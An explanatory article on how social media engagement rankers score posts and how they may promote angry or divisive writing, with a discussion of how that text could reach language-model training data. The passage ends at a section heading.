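# How engagement-ranking algorithms shape the text that language models learn from

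## What is an engagement ranker, and how can it affect a model's training text?

Most large social media platforms use an algorithm called a ranker to pick a few dozen posts from the thousands a user could see and put them in order. An engagement ranker orders posts by predicted engagement, its estimate of what the user will do with each one. Engagement is anything users do with a post that the platform can count, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

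Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter (now X) and Reddit all rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics. Instagram and Twitter switched to this kind of ranking in 2016, and Reddit in 2021. The commercial reason is that people use ranked feeds more. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram tried something close to a chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months.

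Some of the text on these platforms later becomes training data for language models. People wrote that text, and others voted on it, while a ranker determined who saw what. Whether this matters for the model depends on how the ranker works and how text gets from a platform into a training set.

### How a ranker scores a post

X is a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. According to the notes to its May 2026 release (X, 2026), the system gathers candidate posts when a user opens the "For You" feed. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. A retrieval model picks others from accounts the user doesn't follow by comparing posts with a numerical summary of the user's past engagement. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

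A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, scores what is left. It takes in the user's history and estimates the probability that this user will like a given post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, follow its author, block its author, report it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

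score(u, p) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(aᵢ | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, aᵢ is one of the possible actions and wᵢ is its weight. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The sum has no term for anger or accuracy. A post's tone affects its score only by changing the model's predictions of what the user will do.

A small example shows how a less-liked post can win. Take a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the values in X's August 2026 code according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk through the repository with the help of AI. Suppose the ranker is comparing a photograph of a lake with a complaint about cyclists. The probabilities are invented:

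| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake photograph | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.075 |
| Complaint about cyclists | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.170 |

The complaint ranks first, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. But the same code gives a report a weight of −234. If there is a one-in-2,000 chance that the user will report the complaint, and no chance that they will report the photograph, the complaint's score falls by 0.117 to 0.053, below the photograph's. A post's rank therefore depends on which reactions it is likely to get and how the code weights them.

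JOPR explains that these weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, not a count of what earlier viewers did. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the order.

The weighted sum is also only part of the ranker. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and marks down repeated posts by the same author. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments. Many platforms include quality scores. YouTube, for instance, has lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that "platforms maximise engagement" can mean several things, since a company may have one target for the whole business (daily users,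 say), another for deciding whether to launch a feature, and a third inside the ranking formula. The ranker's objective, in the narrow sense, is this third target, the score it sorts by.

### What X has published

Twitter first released its ranking code on March 31, 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. The code didn't include the formula. Twitter changed the weights often and stored them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. It also withheld the trained models for privacy reasons, so outsiders could not run the ranker to find out why a tweet had reached a particular person.

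The early weights strongly favoured replies. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cites former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen's reading that a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27. Twitter soon revised the file, after which a reply counted for 13.5 retweets.

X has since replaced that system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X published the new one on January 20, 2026, after Elon Musk had promised a new release every four weeks. The notes to the May release give the formula but not the weights' values. X added the working weights on August 13, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like").

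The latest release dates from early December 2026. Mick, an X user who goes through every release with an AI model, lists several changed weights in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The table compares them with the August values and those in the revised 2023 file. The figures for the 2023 file come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and Social Media Today. A dash means these sources give no value.

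| Predicted action | 2023, revised (Landian News, Social Media Today) | August 2026 (JOPR, Mick) | December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Reply between users who follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | – | −234 | −234 |

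Numbers in different columns are not strictly comparable, because X changed both the model that makes the predictions and the list of actions it predicts, which grew from ten in 2023 to about sixty in August 2026. Ratios within a column are safer to compare between the two dates. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026.

X may also have stopped treating all replies alike. Mick found that X now labels posts that seem written to attract replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies do not count towards such a post's score. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in use. If it is, a provocative post might gain much less from the replies it provokes than the formula alone suggests. Measurements of real feeds are therefore needed to show whether rankers favour angry posts. Milli, Carroll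 and colleagues (2023) found more anger in Twitter's ranked feed, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

### Votes, engagement and predicted engagement

Discussions of "popular" text often run together three signals that can point in different directions.

A vote is a deliberate judgement. A Reddit user votes a comment up if it seems good and down if it seems bad, and Reddit displays roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes as the comment's karma. Engagement is behaviour, and it doesn't have to involve approval. Predicted engagement is a number the ranker calculates for one user and one post before the user sees the post.

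A Reddit user might downvote a comment and then spend ten minutes arguing underneath it. That is high engagement despite the negative vote, so a ranker that learns from it may predict high engagement the next time a similar comment comes up for this user, and therefore show it.

The boundaries are not always clear. A like is a deliberate act too, but people like posts for many reasons, and platforms pool likes with clicks and viewing time, so it makes more sense to count them as engagement. Cunningham and colleagues also class upvotes and downvotes as engagement. That is reasonable for someone designing a feed, since all of these are inputs to the same predictions. But for training data, it hides an important difference between relying on people's judgement, as a developer does when treating upvotes as a sign of quality, and relying on their behaviour, as when using reply counts.

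Milli and colleagues make a related distinction between revealed preferences, which a platform infers from what users do, and stated preferences, which users report when asked. They asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets from their own feeds and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranker had selected for them.

However, votes depend partly on the ranker. People can only upvote comments they see, so high karma partly reflects how many people the platform showed the comment to. Reddit didn't move to predicted engagement until 2021, so the effect of engagement ranking should be weaker in older Reddit text, although Reddit's earlier ordering also affected what people saw.

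Vote totals and many engagement counts are visible on the page, where anyone can copy them. Predicted engagement, however, stays on the company's servers, differs for every user, and doesn't last long. For example, X stores a user's scored pool of candidate posts for 180 seconds, according to JOPR's reading of the code.

### How ranking could reach a training corpus

A language model learns from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus from the ones before it. Continual pretraining repeats this process on new text, such as a year of posts from one platform. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better.

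Much of a corpus comes from scrapers, which are programs that download web pages. A scraper copies a page regardless of where it ranks in anyone's feed. If the complaint about cyclists topped a million feeds and the lake photograph's caption topped none, a scraper that visited both pages would still get one copy of each. Feed order by itself doesn't affect the corpus, so evidence about what people see in their feeds isn't enough to show what text models are trained on.

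Ranking can still have an effect, but only through one of three routes.

**The selection route.** Popular text may be more likely to get into the corpus. A developer might keep only those web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with enough karma, for example. Suppose that p(x) is the share of some kind of text x among everything people have written, and c(x) is the chance that a document of that kind gets collected. Its share of the corpus is then

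q(x) = p(x) c(x) / Σ p(y) c(y)

where the sum runs over all kinds of text y. If c is the same for everything, it cancels out, and the corpus has the same mix as the original writing however lopsided the feeds were. If 10% of posts are angry and angry posts are twice as likely to get collected, they make up about 18% of the corpus.

In the **adaptation route**, writers may change what they write because of what the ranker rewards. This alters p(x) itself, so it affects even a scraper that collects everything, including posts that nobody read. The advice industry around X illustrates this. Four days after X added its weights, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) passed on tips for working within the system. By the end of the month, Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) had explained reply loops and link penalties to musicians. Mick's thread ends with long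 lists of what the algorithm rewards and penalizes.

Articles like these show that people want to write for the ranker, but not how many succeed or how much their writing changes. Their writing could also change in either direction. For example, if X really does cancel the reply points of posts that fish for replies, writers who follow the advice should produce fewer such posts.

Developers may use votes or engagement counts as training labels. For instance, a developer could collect pairs of Reddit answers to the same question, train a second model to predict which answer got more karma, and then use that model's scores to train an assistant. The assistant would learn from what the audience rewarded as well as what people wrote, so it might drift towards crowd-pleasing answers even if the corpus were perfectly representative.

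All three routes can operate at once, and none of them necessarily favours angry text. An audience that values careful explanations will vote for them. A correlation with popularity is not enough to show that the ranker is responsible, because people liked and shared gripping stories before feeds existed.

If some ranker-favoured text does get through, the model may only learn to predict such text. Any good predictor of internet text must be able to continue an angry thread, but it can do so without writing angrily when someone asks about compost. The model may instead acquire a disposition, a tendency that shows up across many prompts, including ones unrelated to the text that produced it. A model with this kind of disposition might write an argumentative article about library opening hours, or choose the more inflammatory of two equally accurate headlines when a user asks which is better.

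Even that would not mean the model had taken on the ranker's objective. It could pick up an angry style as a habit and use it everywhere, even where anger puts readers off. A model that had learned the objective would adjust to its audience, writing outrage for readers who reply to outrage and gentler text for readers who share landscape photos.

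## Does feed ranking favour angry and divisive writing?

Researchers who compared ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter, and later on X, mostly found more angry, partisan and hostile posts in the ranked feed. A ranker that academics built for Bluesky, a smaller network resembling Twitter, had a similar effect. The evidence from Facebook is mixed. People who moved to a chronological feed there saw less incivility but more untrustworthy content.

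A fair comparison of two feeds needs the same users in both, or users assigned to them at random. Older studies often only counted reactions and found that emotional posts got more of them. Milli and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the ranker didn't favour emotional posts, since some people choose to follow accounts that post them. Comparing two feeds for the same person holds those choices fixed.

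### Two timelines for the same people

Milli and colleagues made this comparison in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while an overlay hid the timeline from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

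For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and judged whether the author expressed out-group animosity. The researchers defined partisanship as distance from the middle of the scale.

Partisanship and out-group animosity were both 0.24 standard deviations (SD) higher in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. The SD is that of ratings in the chronological timeline. If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 SD would move a median rating to about the 59th percentile, and a rise of 0.75 SD would move it to about the 77th. These percentiles are rough because survey answers can take only a few values.

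Anger rose more than either, especially in political tweets:

| Ranked minus chronological timeline, in SD | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets also showed more sadness and anxiety from their authors, with increases about half as large as the increase in anger. Readers felt both angrier and slightly happier (by 0.12 SD for happiness) after reading them. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and calmer, reasoning that platforms choose rankers partly by whether users come back. Readers also felt worse about their political out-group (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side after reading ranked tweets.

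Readers may misjudge a stranger's mood, particularly a political opponent's, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves. The overall pattern was the same. GPT-4 has its own biases and was given only the text, without images or links, but its agreement with the human readers is reassuring. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for everyone.

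### What people said they wanted

The last row of the table shows that users wanted the political tweets chosen by the ranker less than those in their chronological timelines. People use Twitter more when it ranks their timeline, but this result makes it hard to defend the ranker as simply giving them what they want.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranker. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This third timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

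However, most of the improvement came from removing the other side's posts. Attacks on the reader's own group became less common, while attacks on the reader's out-group stayed about as common as before, so participants were not rejecting hostility in general. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, the timeline became much less hostile and didn't tilt further towards the reader's own side.

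This is a weak test of what such a ranker would do on a whole platform, because it had only twenty tweets per person to choose from and the engagement ranker had picked half of them. Civil posts from political opponents might do well if the pool had more of them. But the comparison shows that the choice of ranking signal matters even when the users and available posts stay the same.

### An audit of X with artificial users

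Results from early 2023 may be out of date. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) collected more recent data for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined demographic details with political views. GPT-4o read each post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts had eight sessions a day, half in the ranked "For You" feed and half in the chronological "Following" feed. Together, they saw posts more than 200,000 times.

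An automatic classifier labelled posts as toxic. A post counted as polarising only if it distinguished between groups and set them in a moral conflict, for example by blaming one of them or presenting it as a threat; being political was not enough. The ranked shares in the table were calculated from the chronological shares and the relative changes.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Relative change |
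|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |

The averages do not show how much the results differed between users. Toxic posts were 80.3% more common in the ranked feed for accounts with left-leaning personas, but did not change significantly for those with right-leaning personas. Polarising posts increased for both, by 36.9% and 25.8% respectively. Right-leaning accounts were also shown more right-leaning posts without a significant rise in toxicity, so X's promotion of those posts does not by itself explain the extra toxicity.

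The artificial accounts never wrote anything, so if the ranker learned from their behaviour that they would engage with toxic posts, it did so from their likes, follows and opened replies. It could also have relied on how other people had reacted to the same posts.

Real people might not behave like GPT-4o, which had instructions to react to at least one post in five. The accounts were new, and an election is an unusual time. The "For You" feed also includes posts from strangers, which the "Following" feed doesn't, so the numbers reflect both the wider pool of posts and the ranking.

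### Are replies to blame?

X's formula gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so it may favour posts that start arguments. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, using the feeds of 715 US users from September and October 2024. They examined which posts from accounts each person followed were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They left out posts from other accounts because "For You" draws on a wider pool than the accounts a person follows, which would have complicated the comparison.

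The researchers measured values rather than anger. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranker promoted. So when X chose among posts from those accounts, it tended to pick the ones that fitted people's values less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

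The ranker promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. That isn't the same as promoting anger, because a post about any of these values can be calm or angry.

For the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the researchers also recorded what participants did. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but given their weight in the formula, Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, the ranker predicts more replies to similar posts, and it then shows the Democrat more of them.

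Their observational data can't establish this. Nobody changed how often participants replied or how much a reply counted, so there is no way to know whether their feeds would have looked different if they hadn't replied. The data are also limited. Of the 961 interactions by 149 people, 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, which is very few to divide between two parties.

An alternative explanation is that X promotes right-leaning posts to everyone, so Democrats see more posts that clash with their values even if they never reply to any. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, X promoted right-leaning posts about equally to left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

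Another large sample of posts gives little sign that the ranker favours arguments. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected about 268,000 posts from each kind of feed in 2023. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, against 2,781 likes and 145 comments in the chronological feed. The ranked feed therefore had 5.5 comments per hundred likes and the chronological feed had 5.2. A few very popular posts dominate these averages, so the comparison is crude, but a ranker that mainly promoted arguments should produce a bigger gap.

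Some coverage of the values study claims more than its data support. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although likes and reposts in the study showed the opposite pattern. Epstein was more careful in an interview with Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, calling the study observational and declining to speculate much about the gap between the parties. The gap might come from a larger supply of right-wing posts on X, or from Democrats being more willing to engage with posts they disagree with.

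### A ranker that researchers controlled

When hostile posts do well on X, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is predicted engagement or some other adjustment by the company. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so William Brady and colleagues wrote their own ranker and tested it on real users, as Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes.

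Researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. Another was chronological. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

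The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This is the best evidence that ranking by predicted engagement can promote outrage even without a company's hidden rules. The change after the election also suggests that the size of the effect depends on what people are talking about, so a single percentage would be misleading even for one ranker on one platform.

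The third feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts relative to the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. The percentages may not apply to X or Facebook, because Bluesky's users lean left and a home-made ranker only approximates a commercial one.

Other researchers have added a penalty for hostility to the ranking score. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 9,386 social media users kept their platform's normal ranking or got one of five alternatives. One alternative scored posts for qualities that help people get along across divides, then subtracted a score for qualities such as moral outrage and alienation.

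### When the chronological feed is worse

In the largest test on Facebook and Instagram, turning off ranking did not make feeds better in every respect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election.

On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content than people who kept the normal ranking. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's normal ranking therefore showed people less untrustworthy content but more uncivil content.

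This makes sense if the ranker used quality scores as well as predicted engagement. Many platforms also use surveys that ask people whether a post was worth seeing. A group of platform staff, whose conclusions Milli and colleagues summarise, say the answers tend to correlate with the measures companies use to track harmful content. A chronological feed removes these protections along with the engagement predictions.

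Chronological order has its own bias towards whoever posts most often, so a page that posts frequently and has a poor record for accuracy can fill a feed even if nobody likes its posts. The Facebook and Instagram experiment compared complete feeds, so it couldn't separate this effect from the loss of quality signals. Either could explain the extra untrustworthy content.

On X, ranking reduced news outlets' share of the feed the most. Gauthier and colleagues found that news outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Entertainment accounts gained more, rising from 42.4% to 51.6%. Engagement ranking therefore promotes more than angry posts, and much of what it promotes is probably harmless fun.

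Ranking also reduced political content on Facebook and Instagram but increased it on X. In 2023, conservative posts were 19.9% more common in X's ranked feed, while liberal posts were only 3.1% more common. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's ranker favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so the change of owner can't fully explain this imbalance.

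A partisan tilt in a feed may also not come from engagement, so it is not always evidence of what engagement rewards. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, researchers trained automated accounts on Democratic, Republican or non-partisan videos and recorded what TikTok recommended next. Visible engagement figures could not explain the partisan skews in the recommendations, and the researchers could not tell whether the skews came from user behaviour that had trained the system or from a rule inside it.

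### What people see and what they believe

Readers do not necessarily become more hostile when their feed does. *Consensus or conflict?*, a literature review of simulations, audits and experiments on recommender systems, found more evidence that people were exposed to content that might polarise them than that their attitudes had changed.

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes after three months of chronological feeds. Companion experiments with Meta, which reduced how many posts users saw from like-minded sources or how many reshared posts they saw, changed no attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess.

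One weakness of these experiments is that they all took away something people were already used to. Gauthier and colleagues tested changes in both directions by including US users of X who had been using the ranked feed and others who had been using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

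Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other.

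The researchers think the accounts people follow explain part of this asymmetry. Users who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and they would keep seeing those activists' posts after going back to chronological order. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had used the chronological feed throughout. But the two groups had chosen different settings before the experiment, so they may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

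The accounts someone follows partly reflect what a ranker showed them in earlier years. If the ranker led them to follow angry accounts, their chronological feed is angrier too, and the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds understates the ranker's total effect. This problem affects every comparison with a chronological feed, including the one by Milli and colleagues.

Reranking only the hostile posts seems to have a clearer effect on attitudes than replacing the whole feed. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarisation. Milli and colleagues report that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how often participants liked and shared posts. Replacing the whole feed changes the amount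 of news, entertainment and politics at once, and the effects of those changes might partly cancel out.

In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But Northwestern University reports no significant change in what they posted, liked or shared over the two months. People can misjudge what others find acceptable without much changing how they write, at least for a while.

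### Which kinds of writing gain most

Ranked feeds seem to favour writing that sets one group against another more reliably than they favour rude language. The two can differ because someone can express contempt for a group without swearing. In the X audit, polarising posts gained with both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, whereas toxic posts gained only with left-leaning ones. Milli and colleagues also found higher out-group animosity in the Twitter users' ratings, among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants.

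Anger had the largest increase in the Twitter study, and outrage had one of the largest on Bluesky. We can't tell which platform's ranker favours anger more, because the Twitter study measured the change in standard deviations of readers' ratings, while the Bluesky study measured the percentage change in labelled posts. Facebook's ranker increased incivility but not untrustworthy content, so evidence that a platform promotes one kind of bad writing should not count as evidence that it promotes another.

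The differences are also smaller in absolute terms than the relative changes suggest. Out of a hundred posts on X, the ranked feed had about one or two more toxic posts and four or five more polarising ones than the chronological feed. More than 80 of the hundred were not polarising at all. A small difference could still matter to writers if it determines which posts reach a large audience.

None of these studies measured sensationalism itself, such as exaggerated claims or headlines that withhold the main point. None of the comparisons with a chronological feed covered Reddit. The figures for X come from 2023 and 2024. X has since changed how it counts replies, so its current ranker may favour provocation less than it did then.

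## How much of the pattern comes from readers and writers?

An engagement ranker promotes angry posts only if people react to them more than to calm ones. People often do, and they bought sensational newspapers long before feeds existed, so readers are responsible for part of the pattern in ranked feeds. But their taste is less consistent than people usually assume when they talk about "outrage". It changes with the topic, and what readers click on differs from what they share.

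Writers matter more than readers for training data, because a change in what they write alters the text itself. Experiments show that likes can teach people to post outrage. The rankers' share of the blame is much harder to determine, because the number of likes a post gets depends on both the audience and the ranker.

### Moral-emotional words and retweets

The best-known evidence about readers concerns moral-emotional language, meaning words that express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, counted such words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They classed a word as moral-emotional if it appeared in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words, as "hate" does. They estimated how retweets changed with each extra moral-emotional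 word, adjusting for the author's follower count and for links and images, among other things.

The results are ratios. A ratio of 1.20 means that a tweet with one more such word gets 20% more retweets on average, and a tweet with two more gets 44% more (1.20 × 1.20).

| Topic | Moral-emotional words | Purely emotional words | Purely moral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 1.19 | 1.00 (not significant) | 0.98 (not significant) |
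| Same-sex marriage | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Climate change | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

On average, each moral-emotional word went with 20% more retweets. Many of these words are positive, although the figure is often quoted as evidence that outrage spreads. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. People were mostly celebrating at the time, often with the hashtag #lovewins. In the tweets about climate change, each negative word went with 31% more retweets, and positive words made no significant difference. A ranking algorithm that had learned from these retweets would have promoted positive tweets about same-sex marriage and negative tweets about climate change.

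Moral-emotional tweets also spread more within a political camp than across camps. In tweets about gun control, each moral-emotional word had a 20% stronger effect on spread among people on the author's own side than among people on the other side. In tweets about climate change, the effect was 34% stronger.

### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Before any adjustments, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more retweets in tweets about COVID-19 and 28% more in tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. In the other four collections, these words were associated with fewer retweets or had no significant association. The available data allowed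 the original adjustments only for the COVID-19 and Mueller collections. After those adjustments, the COVID-19 association disappeared and the Mueller association remained.

They then ran a deliberately absurd test, counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In four of the six collections, tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets. In five, the letter count predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did. One possible reason is that longer tweets contain more of every letter and may also contain more worth sharing.

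Burton and colleagues also ran dozens of defensible versions of the regression on their three largest collections, varying the adjustments and whether the most retweeted tweets were included. Depending on the version, moral-emotional words could appear to increase retweets, reduce them or have no effect. For tweets about #MeToo, the median estimate was slightly negative.

Later work supports a smaller effect than the original 20%. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the analysis on 849,266 new messages and found 15% more sharing per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, the estimate was 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry on *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives the published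 estimate as 13%.

Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't answer the objection about the letters. If tweets with moral-emotional words differ from other tweets in some way that nobody measured, a larger sample will have the same problem.

Better measurement might also change the size of the effect. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to judge the moral content of tweets in nine of the earlier collections. Moral content was associated with significantly more retweets in seven of them. The ratio for COVID-19 tweets was 3.35, compared with 1.15 using a dictionary. These are early results, and the jump is hard to explain. The model correctly judged whether a tweet was moral 72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for the dictionaries, which seems too small an improvement to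 reveal an effect several times larger. The two methods may also use different units, since a dictionary counts words and a model can label a whole tweet.

Words about the other side may increase sharing more than moral words do. In a study of US media outlets and politicians on Facebook and Twitter, each word referring to the political out-group raised the odds of a share by 67%, according to the University of Cambridge. This fits the audits of ranked feeds, where posts that set groups against each other gained more reliably than rude ones. But the pattern may not hold everywhere. *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter* (Dolan, 2024) describes research on four national elections in Spain in which praise for a user's own party spread better than attacks on its opponents.

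### Clicking in private and sharing in public

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, and the website Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, ran thousands of them. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different readers at random and counted the clicks. A difference in clicks must therefore come from the headline or, in some tests, the picture beside it.

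Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to the click rate, which averaged 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

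The results for particular emotions were less expected. Words about sadness raised clicks, words about fear lowered them, and words about anger had no significant effect. Moral words lowered clicks, although moral-emotional words are associated with more retweets on Twitter. In a more exploratory analysis, some combinations of emotions, including outrage, were associated with more clicks, so the experiments don't show that readers are indifferent to outrage.

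Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click and share differently because clicks are private, while shares show friends and followers what a person stands for. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a similar theory, in which people share moral-emotional posts partly to reinforce their group identity, and likes and algorithms strengthen that tendency.

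If this is right, "what readers want" depends on which behaviour a platform counts. A ranker that learned mainly from clicks would favour sad and negative headlines, and one that learned mainly from reposts would favour moral and partisan ones. The company chooses how much weight each behaviour gets, so what looks like readers' taste partly reflects that choice.

Upworthy advertised itself as a source of positive news, so its readers were not typical, but this makes their preference for negative headlines more striking. Studies of sharing find much bigger effects. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* reports that users were 1.91 times as likely to share negative articles as positive ones, in a study of 95,282 articles from four British and American newspapers. However, the study compared different stories, and users may have shared the negative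 ones more because they were more important.

### Sensation without a feed

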